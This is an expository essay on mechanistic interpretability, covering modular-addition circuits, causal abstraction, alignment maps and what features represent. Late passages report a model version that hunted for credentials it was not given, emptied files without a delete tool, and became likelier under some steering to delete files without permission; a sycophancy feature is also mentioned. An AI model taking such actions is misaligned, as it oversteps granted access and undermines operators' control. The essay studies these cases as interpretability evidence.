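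The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling the angle of 7 gives 2, the correct sum. Doubling is necessary because 1 + 1 and 7 + 7 both equal 2 on the dial, although their midpoints lie in opposite directions. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

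The scores therefore differ between the two algorithms:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to 0 for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With only one circle, this network was right 32.8% of the time, and it was never right for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it was right 91.4% of the time, while the network with ordinary attention was always right. The researchers also adjusted how much the attention could vary, and found a fairly sharp switch between the two algorithms.

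In both networks, the circles cause the correct answers. This is enough to predict that removing circles would damage performance. Knowing how the second network combines the circles would also let someone predict which sums it would get wrong.

### One mechanism or two

Later work has cast doubt on the contrast. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat Clock and Pizza as two versions of one strategy, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on that circle, and a few circles together single out the right one. The number of circles a network needs grows only with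 the logarithm of the modulus.

Later in 2025, much the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they grouped the neurons after the attention layer by circle and looked at the inputs to each group. The inputs formed a filled disc in both the "Clock" and "Pizza" networks, and in each network two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance. If the Clock network had already added the angles at that point, its inputs should have formed a circle. The team also proved that the Clock pattern can't occur there if each neuron receives the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*, and the two waves' starting points follow the same distribution. They found that trained networks nearly always meet these conditions and concluded that the Clock does not arise naturally.

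The two networks still differ in their outputs. Zhong and colleagues measured how far the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs, on a scale where 0 is complete dependence and 1 is none. The constant-attention network got 0.17 and the other got 0.85. Two networks can therefore start the same way and diverge later. Whether they share one mechanism or have two depends on how detailed the description is meant to be.

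None of this overturns the ablation results of Nanda and colleagues, since removing the five circles still ruins their network's performance. The account of how such networks combine the two angles has changed, but the ablations never tested that step directly. The evidence for the circles has held up better, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes them as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

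### Used, relevant, organised

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose five principles for inferring a mechanism from experimental results. The modular-addition networks illustrate all five.

| Principle | Modular addition |
|---|---|
| Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis | The disc appears in groups of neurons, not in any single neuron |
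| Distinguish represented information from information the network uses | The embeddings of Nanda and colleagues' network contain six circles, but later parts make significant use of only five |
| Distinguish causal relevance from causal role | Removing circles does damage whether the network multiplies or averages |
| Distinguish the roles of parts from their organisation | Several circles together correct the errors that each would make alone |
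| Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the unit | The circles recur in many networks, while accounts of the next step have changed |

Every result depends on how researchers measure it. Patching, for instance, can give different results when researchers change how they corrupt the input or score the output.

Hu and colleagues take several examples from neuroscience. In one, suddenly silencing a brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbed other parts of the circuit, so the disruption was poor evidence of what the region itself does. Self-repair in language models complicates ablations for a related reason. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation they think a part performs, then use this to predict which later quantities should change under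 an intervention and which should not.

An experiment on mice shows why we need separate evidence for how parts are organised. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of a motor area are active in a way that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity pattern soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Evidently each side can hold the plan and help restore the other. Researchers could not have learned this by silencing only one side, just as they could not learn how g2 and g3 share their work by ablating only g3.

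The principles do not specify how much evidence is enough at any step, but they help researchers state how much a result has shown. For example, "the model uses this feature, but its role is unknown" is clearer than "this feature underlies the behaviour".

### Whether safety needs the whole mechanism

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that safe use of AI requires knowledge of how a system's parts work together. Many existing tools answer narrow questions, such as which parts of an input influenced one decision. But there are too many possible inputs to test them all, and explaining single decisions isn't enough to predict what a system will do in new situations. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that sticking a label reading "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify it as a phone. Highlighting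 the label would not explain why CLIP relied on it. The explanation was that CLIP has neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. An airport weapons scanner with the same weakness could be dangerous.

Chris Olah and colleagues traced how the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves. The circuit that does this has about 50,000 parameters. To check their account, they set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is stronger evidence about organisation than an ablation would give, because a wrong account of how the parts fit together would probably have produced a circuit that didn't work.

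The Pizza network supports Kästner and Crook, since its mechanism explains which sums it gets wrong when it loses circles. But the same research is a reason to doubt that safety can depend on explaining whole systems. Researchers were still revising the account of a one-layer network almost three years after the first detailed explanation, although nobody disagreed about what the network does. A language model is much larger, and its developers have to decide whether to release it long before anyone could finish explaining it. Even a correct account of one mechanism for harmful behaviour would not rule out a second, and ablation is a poor way to find a mechanism that only matters when the first one fails. With CLIP, a partial explanation was enough for researchers to predict the trouble with labels. They had found the neurons that respond to both words and pictures, but did not know how the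 rest of the model works.

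## Implementation: features as the variables of an algorithm

The Clock and the Pizza are algorithms, and someone can follow either without knowing any of a network's weights. An algorithm has a few variables and a rule for computing each one from others. The claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore stronger than the claim that certain features are working parts. Each feature must play the role of a particular variable, and the features must affect one another and the output as the variables do.

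The obvious candidate algorithm for the same-relation network compares the objects in each pair and answers "yes" if the two comparisons have the same result. The network gives the same output as this algorithm on all sixteen inputs, but so would a network that had memorised the answers. The theory of causal abstraction provides a stricter test, which also compares the network and the algorithm under interventions.

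### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues first write both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable from others. Running the model means working out all the values in order, and intervening means replacing a variable's rule with a fixed value. The same-relation network has thirteen variables: four inputs, eight hidden neurons and the output. The algorithm has seven: the inputs A1 to A4, the comparisons B1 and B2, and the answer C.

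Two translations connect the models. One, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and the other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Here L is the network (the low-level model) and H is the algorithm (the high-level model). On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The condition is that both orders lead to the same place.

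A constructive abstraction also requires us to assign each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and to read its value from that group alone. In the same-relation network, B1 gets h1 and h2, and its value is "same" if they are equal and "different" if not. B2 gets h3 and h4 and works the same way. C is "yes" if y is at most 0. The neurons g1 to g4 belong to no variable.

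*Causal Abstraction* shows that every such alignment can be broken down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Here we ignore the second layer, merge h1 with h2, and count the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) as a single value, "different". We merge values because finer distinctions can mislead. If a bird pecks at anything red, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

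To test the alignment, we copy the values of h1 and h2 from the network's run on a source input into its run on a base input. We get the algorithm's prediction by taking B1 from the source and B2 from the base. There are 16 × 16 = 256 ordered pairs of inputs. After the swap, the network's output is |d1′ − d2| − 0.99(d1′ + d2), where d1′ comes from the source and d2 from the base. This is at most 0 exactly when d1′ equals d2, which is when the algorithm outputs "yes". The prediction is therefore correct for all 256 pairs, so the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of correct predictions, is 100%.

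A score like this should be compared with a baseline. According to the algorithm, only 128 of the 256 swaps should change the answer, so swaps that had no effect would still score 50%. Other candidates for the first comparison score above 50% even though they are wrong.

| What we swap as the first comparison | Correct predictions out of 256 | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 256 | 100% |
| h1 alone | 176 | 69% |
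| g3 | 160 | 62.5% |
| Something with no effect | 128 | 50% |

Although g3 always equals d1, it does not act as the algorithm's variable, because swapping its value leaves g1 and g2 unchanged. Two features can therefore be equivalent under determination but differ in IIA.

Even a perfect IIA score covers only values that the network reaches on some input. If we replace h1 and h2 with their averages, which are equal, the rule for B1 gives "same", but the network responds as if the first pair differed. *Causal Abstraction* avoids this conflict by leaving the translation undefined for values that no input produces. The implementation claim is then true, but we can't use it to predict the effects of this kind of ablation, or of steering a feature beyond its usual range.

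### Distributed alignment search

The same-relation network has tidy groups of neurons because someone built it by hand. Training rarely produces such groups. Geiger and colleagues report that, in networks that learned the task from examples, they could not match groups of neurons directly to the algorithm's variables. They found a match after rotating a layer's activations, a reversible change of coordinates in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations.

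Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a suitable rotation automatically. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, swapping neurons assumes that a variable sits in a particular set of them, whereas DAS looks for it among all the directions in a layer. A researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer, and the number of coordinates k that the variable may occupy. DAS then takes many pairs of inputs and copies the k coordinates from source to base. If r_base and r_source are the layer's activations on the two inputs, the new activations are

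r_new = (I − QᵀQ)·r_base + QᵀQ·r_source

The k rows of Q are the directions that DAS learns. QᵀQ picks out the part of the activations that lies along those directions, and I − QᵀQ picks out everything else. The rest of the network runs on r_new. DAS compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts Q to make the predicted answer more likely, while the network's weights stay fixed. Finally, the researcher measures IIA on pairs that were not used to adjust Q.

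In the first layer of the same-relation network, the direction that weights h1 and h2 equally would be enough for B1. Swapping along it replaces the base's sum h1 + h2 with the source's and leaves the difference h1 − h2 unchanged. If the base is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the source is (0, 0, 0, 0), then h1 and h2 become 0.5 and −0.5. No input produces these values, but the later neurons use only the sum, which is now 0, so the network outputs "no", as the algorithm predicts.

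Because the algorithm's predictions guide the search, a high score may mean either that the network already contained the variable or that the search was flexible enough to create a match. Restricting the search to rotations limits that flexibility, but the definition of implementation doesn't require this restriction.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The function that re-describes a layer before a swap is called an alignment map, and in principle it could be any reversible function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that without further restrictions on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task.

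| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with all finite texts |
| No lost information | Different inputs produce different activations in every layer |
| Reachable answers | For each layer and each possible answer, some setting of the activations produces that answer without a tie |
| Enough room | The network can give each variable a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one to spare in every layer |
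| Correct answers | The network solves the task on every input |

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It begins with the activation patterns that occur without a swap in that layer. There are only countably many of these, while the real numbers are uncountable, so the map can give every pattern its own number in every new coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole pattern, which determines the value of any variable in any algorithm for the task because the network has lost no information.

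The next step deals with swaps, where copying a coordinate from one input to another usually creates a combination that no input produces. The map has to turn this combination back into activations, and nothing so far settles which ones. The proof therefore uses activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts, so the map is in effect a look-up table that already contains the algorithm's answers. Such activations exist because the network can produce every answer, and there are enough of them for each combination to have its own.

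The theorem doesn't apply to the same-relation network, which breaks the second assumption by treating two matching 0s like two matching 1s. Consider an algorithm that first copies x1 into a variable and then does everything else in a single step. If we set that variable to 1 on the base (0, 0, 0, 0), the algorithm compares it with x2 = 0 and outputs "no". If we do the same on the base (1, 1, 0, 0), it compares the 1 with x2 = 1 and outputs "yes". The two bases have identical activations in both hidden layers of the network, so any swap there has the same effect on both, and no map, however complicated, can match this algorithm to this network.

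Implementation claims can therefore rule something out even with unrestricted maps, if the network discards information. Language models may not discard enough for this to help. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations in every layer, if its weights and activations are exact real numbers. They also checked small trained networks on 1.28 million inputs and found no two inputs with the same activations.

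### What flexible maps can find

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train maps of three kinds. For the simplest kind, they left the neurons as they were and searched for the best groups of them. The linear maps were rotations, as in DAS, though they could also include reflections. The non-linear maps were reversible neural networks, which the researchers could make more flexible by adding layers or neurons.

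The first experiments used small networks with three hidden layers of sixteen neurons, trained on the same-relation task with each object given as a list of four numbers. The networks were more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares both pairs fitted the first two layers much better than the third, so a researcher who used only linear maps would conclude that the two comparisons are easiest to find early in the network. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in all three layers.

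The most flexible maps also reached over 80% IIA on untrained networks. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores too.

None of the maps worked for one algorithm, which copies the first object and then does the rest in one step, like the example with x1. Its IIA stayed near 50%, about what guessing would give. The theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the obstacle. A non-linear map got over 99% of its training examples right when trained on only 1,000, but no more than 55% when trained on 1.28 million. The map was probably too small to memorise that many examples.

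The distances between activations suggest why the task was so hard. Among the inputs, the closest pair with the same comparison results was about half as far apart as the closest pair with different results. By the third layer, it was about 1/45 as far apart. The network still represented the identity of the first object, but inputs that differed only in such details were now very close together. In practice, a map of limited size can therefore exclude algorithms that the theorem allows. But which algorithms it excludes depends on the size of the map and the amount of data, so a failed search is weak evidence that a network does not implement an algorithm.

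The other main experiment used the indirect-object task and four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated, and it outputs the other name.

Only the two larger of the four models learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to the untrained versions of all four. They also matched it, less accurately, to the trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network gives correct answers. If a network can't find the right name by itself but finds it after a swap, some of the ability must come from the map.

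The researchers also followed the 410M model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the most flexible map, with eight layers, achieved nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. The linear maps' scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only on the fully trained model.

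Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify a conclusion they find tempting, that linear maps reveal what the model has learned while flexible maps contribute too much of their own. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

Allowing only linear maps also has a drawback, because a network could store a variable in a way that no linear map can isolate. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) that learned to repeat strings of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the string as the size of the activation along that direction. Someone who tried only linear maps could wrongly conclude that such a network has no variable for each position. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores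 non-linearly, although some of these models' features need more than one dimension. This is a reason to try linear maps first, but most searches so far have assumed linearity, which makes exceptions harder to find. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between missing real variables and accepting invented ones the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Rocks, walls and programs

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a version of this problem when they argued that, on a simple view of computation, practically any physical object performs any computation. Over a minute, a rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states, and a program also passes through a series of states as it runs. We can pair the rock's first state with the program's first, the second with the second, and so on. If such a pairing were enough for implementation, the rock would be running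 the program, and learning that a brain runs one would tell us little about the brain.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that implementation requires more than such a pairing. The pairing covers only what the rock actually did, whereas a computer would also have followed the program if it had started in a different state. A program's state usually has several components, such as the contents of different memory cells. Chalmers required a physical system to have a part for each component, with causal relations among the parts that mirror the program's rules. Nobody has reason to think that a rock meets this standard for an arbitrary program.

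The matches in Sutter and colleagues' theorem meet much of this standard. They hold under interventions, including ones that never occur in normal operation, and each of the algorithm's variables has its own coordinate. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the original ones.

One could reply that a coordinate is not a genuine part of a network, because it may exist only under a contrived re-description. If only neurons and groups of neurons count as parts, the theorem no longer applies. But then the trained networks that matched the same-relation algorithm only after a rotation don't implement it either, and few implementation claims about trained networks would remain. Anyone who wants to keep those claims has to allow some re-descriptions and explain which ones are acceptable.

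### A comparison that nothing uses

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep a minimal notion of implementation. On their definition, a network implements an algorithm, relative to a class of maps, if some map in the class re-describes the network so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of it. They allow the class to include every reversible map. Even a contrived map can be used to control the network, because for any change to one of the algorithm's variables, it specifies an operation on the network that has the predicted effect and leaves the other variables alone. One could even read the proof as a method for finding these operations. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much.

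Their example is a second circuit for the same-relation task, with two internal variables. D1 records whether the first pair matches, but nothing in the circuit uses it. D2 computes the final answer directly from the four inputs, and the output copies D2.

The circuit doesn't look like it implements an algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. Changing D1 never changes the answer, so if we treat D1 as the first comparison and swap it between inputs, the IIA is 50%. But we can re-describe the circuit with B1 equal to D1, and B2 equal to "same" if D1 and D2 have the same value and "different" otherwise. B2 then records whether the second pair matches. If the first pair matches, for example, the answer is "yes" exactly when the second pair matches too. Under this description, the circuit implements the algorithm perfectly.

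Suppose both pairs match in the base, so D1 is 1 and D2 is 1 (for "yes"), and the first pair differs in the source. We want to change B1 to "different" and keep B2 at "same". B2 depends on whether D1 and D2 agree, so we must change both to 0. The output copies D2 and becomes "no", as the algorithm predicts. But D2 was already the circuit's answer, and the map itself compared the two comparisons and wrote the result to D2.

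No linear map could do this. After a swap, D2 has to be 1 exactly when an odd number of three values are 1: the source's D1, the base's D1 and the base's D2. A weighted sum with a cut-off can't test whether the number of 1s is odd. In this case, allowing only linear maps gives the verdict most people would want.

The example also shows that a perfect match may not tell us where a variable is represented. B2 is represented by whether D1 and D2 agree, not by either one alone. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions does not tell us where the low-level model represents each variable. Claiming to have found the part of a network that makes a comparison is therefore a stronger claim than saying that the network implements an algorithm that includes the comparison.

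The minimal notion is consistent but isn't informative on its own. Suppose we already know that a network solves a task and meets the theorem's other assumptions. If any reversible map is allowed, saying "it implements this algorithm" rules out nothing further, because the network also implements every other algorithm that fits and solves the task. The claim becomes informative when its author names a narrower class of maps, because there might have been no match within that class. Geiger and colleagues would not disagree, but they think the right class depends on what we want the explanation for.

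### Predicting new cases

They argue that we usually want to know what a system will do in situations nobody has observed yet, or after further training. Suppose a child solves the same-relation task with shapes and faces, and we think she does it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect her to succeed with shapes and arrows. If she fails, she was not solving the earlier task by a general comparison of relations.

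To pass a similar test, a network must represent new objects with the same internal variables it uses for old ones. A map that follows how the network processes inputs gives us some reason to expect this, but a look-up table fitted to the old inputs does not.

One of Sutter and colleagues' additional experiments supports this view. In their main experiment with Pythia, the training and test data for the map shared names but no sentences. When they tested with new names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410M model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still achieved perfect IIA, and the linear map did reasonably well. With new names, then, even a very flexible map matched the algorithm only to the model that had learned the task.

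The small networks show why this test is not enough by itself. Their objects were lists of random numbers, so nearly every object in the test data was new, yet flexible maps still reached over 80% on untrained networks. Comparing two lists of numbers is simple enough that a map might learn to do it in general. Its correct predictions on new cases would then come from the map's own computation, not the network's. Testing on new cases can therefore detect whether a map has memorised particular names, but not whether it has learned the task itself.

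*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether knowing the algorithm a model implements on familiar prompts helps to predict which unfamiliar prompts it will answer correctly. In one task, a model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The algorithm checks the price against each bound and answers "yes" if the price passes both checks. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign doesn't affect the correct answer, but changes of this kind made the models less accurate.

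Their best method, counterfactual simulation, takes the activations that carry the algorithm's variable on the unfamiliar prompt, copies them into many familiar prompts that the model answered correctly, and checks whether the model now gives the answer it gave to the unfamiliar prompt. If it does so regardless of the familiar prompt, the answer probably came from the variable, as the algorithm requires, and the method predicts that it is correct. If the result varies between prompts, the answer probably depended on something irrelevant. The other method, value probing, measures how clearly the variable's activations fall on one side of the boundary between its possible values.

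Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, including indirect-object identification and multiple-choice exam questions. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. On familiar kinds of prompt, methods based on the algorithm's variables did about as well as the model's confidence, or slightly better. On unfamiliar kinds, they did considerably better than earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or activations chosen without regard to their causal role. Counterfactual simulation improved the average score by 13.84%.

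This is good evidence that a claim about implementation can be informative about cases beyond those that supported it. It doesn't settle which maps to allow, because Huang and colleagues located the variables with DAS and so used only linear maps. A more flexible map might have predicted the models' mistakes less well, or just as well. Counterfactual simulation also assumes that correct answers to new prompts come from the same algorithm as correct answers to old ones. If a model used a different but equally good algorithm for prices in lira, counterfactual simulation could wrongly predict mistakes.

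## Representation: explaining behaviour by what a feature stands for

In the price-checking task, one variable of the algorithm records whether the price is above the lower bound. Researchers might match some activations to this variable and conclude that the model answered "yes" because it represented the price as high enough. They are then attributing a meaning to the activations, which goes beyond a claim about implementation. Interpretability researchers often make such claims, for example that a model misled a user because a feature for deception was active.

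### The pattern and what it stands for

In the same-relation network, the vehicle for the second comparison is the pattern of activity in h3 and h4, and the content is what that pattern stands for. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs already have meanings, and suggest that h3 and h4 get theirs from the role they play in the algorithm. If x3 and x4 encode the expressions on two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown, h3 and h4 represent whether the expressions match. If we use the same network for arrows, with 1 for up and 0 for down, every weight, activation and answer stays the same, but h3 and h4 now represent whether the arrows point the same way.

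What a feature represents can depend on things outside the network, a view philosophers call externalism. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) illustrates it with Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet where a different liquid looks and behaves just like water. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid, even if everything inside their heads is the same as in ours. Finding out what a feature represents may therefore require looking at the model's inputs and training as well as its activations.

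### Three conditions for representing something

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) draws on philosophical theories of representation to propose that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. Harding regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory, which philosophers could develop in different ways.

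The amount of information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

This is how much learning h reduces uncertainty about Z. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the second pair matches. Knowing h3 and h4 removes all of it, while knowing h4 alone removes only 0.31 bits. In a language model, researchers estimate this quantity with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activations.

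Carrying information is too common to be enough for representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that smoke carries information about fire even when no system interprets it. Harding proposes testing whether a system uses information by intervening to reduce that information while leaving everything else alone. If the output gets worse, the system was using the information. The neurons h3 and h4 pass this test, since replacing their activations with zeros or averages causes errors on half the inputs, as it does for h1 and h2.

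The neuron g4 carries the full bit, yet holding it at 0 never causes an error, as with g3. But Harding's intervention is supposed to make a probe less certain, and a probe that reads g4 would be least certain at about 0.5. Holding g4 at 0.5 causes errors on the four inputs where only the first pair differs. Harding's test would count the information as used on those inputs, even though the network doesn't need it.

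Language models add a difficulty, because nobody knows how their later layers read the information. Harding suggests training many probes, each a plausible stand-in for the later layers, and looking for an intervention that makes all their predictions less certain but leaves probes for other properties unaffected. Suppose a model correctly chooses "waves" over "wave" in "The man with the children waves at us". An intervention meant to remove the information that "man" is singular might also disrupt the model's analysis of the sentence's grammar, and the resulting error would then be little evidence that the model represents number. If no intervention can separate two properties, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

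### Getting it wrong

We can make h3 and h4 misrepresent the second pair. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), both faces smile and the correct answer is "yes". If we set h3 to 1, the neurons enter a state that normally occurs when the expressions differ, and the output becomes 0.01, which means "no". Setting h3 back to 0 restores the correct answer.

Harding's test for misrepresentation is a correction of this kind. If the language model BERT labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb, the researcher should change the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, keep everything else the same as far as possible, and see whether BERT becomes more likely to label the sentence grammatical.

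The test can fail when two errors cancel. If we set both h1 and h3 to 1 on (1, 1, 1, 1), the network misrepresents both pairs and correctly answers "yes". Correcting only h3 would make the answer wrong, so the test would not count h3 and h4 as misrepresenting anything. Harding includes the third condition because misrepresentation is supposed to explain failure, as representation explains success. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the condition on related grounds, arguing that neither explains anything on its own.

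The possibility of error also matters because it leaves open what a feature represents. If a feature is active for smiling faces and some frowning ones, it may represent smiles and sometimes be wrong, or it may accurately represent a broader category that includes those frowns. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that follows the same-relation algorithm except for a mistake on one input. We could also say the network perfectly implements a slightly different algorithm that includes the exception. To call the exception an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits the network less well.

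### How features get their labels

A large SAE has millions of features, so researchers usually show a language model the texts that activate a feature most and ask it to describe what they have in common. To score the description, they can have a model use it to predict the feature's activations on new texts, then calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose we did this for h4. The label "the second pair differs" is true of all four inputs that activate h4, but it is also true of four inputs that don't, so its correlation with h4 is only 0.58. The label "x3 is 0 and x4 is 1" has a correlation of 1. Someone who saw only the inputs that activate h4 could not tell which label was better.

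A perfect score still leaves the feature's effects open. "The second pair differs" has a correlation of 1 with g4, the neuron we can hold at 0 without causing any errors. The score is evidence for Harding's first condition and does not bear on the second. (Labels can even score well on features from networks with random weights.)

The best-known labelled feature dates from 2024, when Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had 34 million features, of which only around 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude kept talking about the bridge. This was good evidence that the feature was related to bridges and could affect what the model wrote. But Chalmers points out that other bridges could also activate it, so it may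 represent the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes activate by mistake, or it may represent a wider class.

Chalmers also mentions a feature labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters the user. A person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, and the same may be true of a model. The feature might therefore be part of a tendency to flatter, or it might represent the concept of flattery, and the label fits both.

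Amplifying a feature also gives limited evidence of what it represents. In a study of steering with labelled features, Anthropic found that the model's general abilities declined significantly outside a range of steering strengths that was the same for every feature tested. Odd behaviour outside that range may be due more to damage to the model than to what the feature represents.

### A feature for unsafe code

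In 2026, Anthropic reported on a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in its model Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a coding task and searched for them in places it should not have. The feature was active on and off throughout, most strongly when the model suggested reading another program's memory, a pattern that fits the label well.

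The researchers steered the feature in both directions on this task, and the model searched for credentials less either way. When they lowered it, the model did not consider searching and carried on by ordinary means. When they raised it, the model often called the task unsafe and refused, although from the label alone one might expect it to take more risks. In some other situations, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely, and a larger one led to refusals.

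Anthropic's explanation is that the feature combines the idea of a risky action with a negative attitude towards it, so a small push makes the model think of the action and a large one makes it refuse. As evidence, the researchers found that, of the emotion directions they compared with the feature, the ten most similar were all for negative, intense emotions. However, even the closest three had a similarity of only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction. Whether or not the explanation is right, "unsafe and risky code" could describe part of a plan or part of a warning, and the activations alone did not show which.

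Anthropic is less careful about another episode, in which a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic says that the model was ignoring an implied restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong", but its report gives no evidence that the feature affected what the model did in this episode. An active feature is also not a reliable sign that a model is doing what the label describes. When Anthropic used such features to monitor training, it had to discard cases in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it.

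Predictions based on labels can also succeed. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 named emotions. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave one direction per emotion, labelled with the emotion used to make it. To check that these directions tracked more than wording, they used prompts such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only the dose. The directions' activations changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

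The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Without steering, the scores ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for being trusted with something important. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the directions that correlated most with the model's preferences also tended to change them most.

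A label that predicts one effect may not predict another. In Mythos Preview, steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, more likely, while steering towards "frustration" or "paranoia" made them less likely. Anthropic had not expected this result, which suggests that positive emotions lead the model to act immediately and negative ones lead it to reason first.

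### Whether content does any work

The faces and arrows suggest an objection to all explanations of this kind. On (1, 1, 0, 1), h4 is active, and the weights turn its activity into the answer "no". The calculation would be the same if h4 stood for a difference between arrows, or for nothing at all. Anyone who knows the weights and activations can predict every answer without mentioning content, so content seems to play no role. Harding agrees that the vehicle, not the content, interacts with the rest of the system. Chalmers grants that the algorithm and its interaction with the environment might in principle be enough to explain and predict everything an AI system does.

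For a single output, I see no good answer to the objection.

The activations and weights already explain why the network produced its answer. Content is useful because one description of it can cover many activation patterns. The network can register a mismatch in the second pair by activating h3 or h4, and both patterns have the same content and the same effect on the answer. Another network might represent the mismatch with a direction spread over hundreds of neurons. Someone who knows that a network represents the second comparison and uses it correctly can predict how the answer will change when the second pair changes, without knowing which neurons are involved.

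Within this network, "h3 + h4 = 1" groups the two patterns just as well as a claim about content does, but it doesn't specify which situations will produce them. A claim about content connects situations in the world to behaviour, so it applies to inputs whose activations nobody has calculated. It can also turn out to be wrong. Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the child in their example has an internal state that represents sameness only within a limited domain, if at all, if she failed with arrows.

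What a feature stands for may also help explain why a trained network has its weights. Harding borrows the philosopher Nicholas Shea's idea that a component represents what it correlates with if the correlation helps explain how the system performs a task it has learned. If training strengthened the connections from a "second pair differs" signal to the output, it did so because the signal correlated with mismatched pairs in the training data. A signal that correlated with something else would probably have ended up with different connections.

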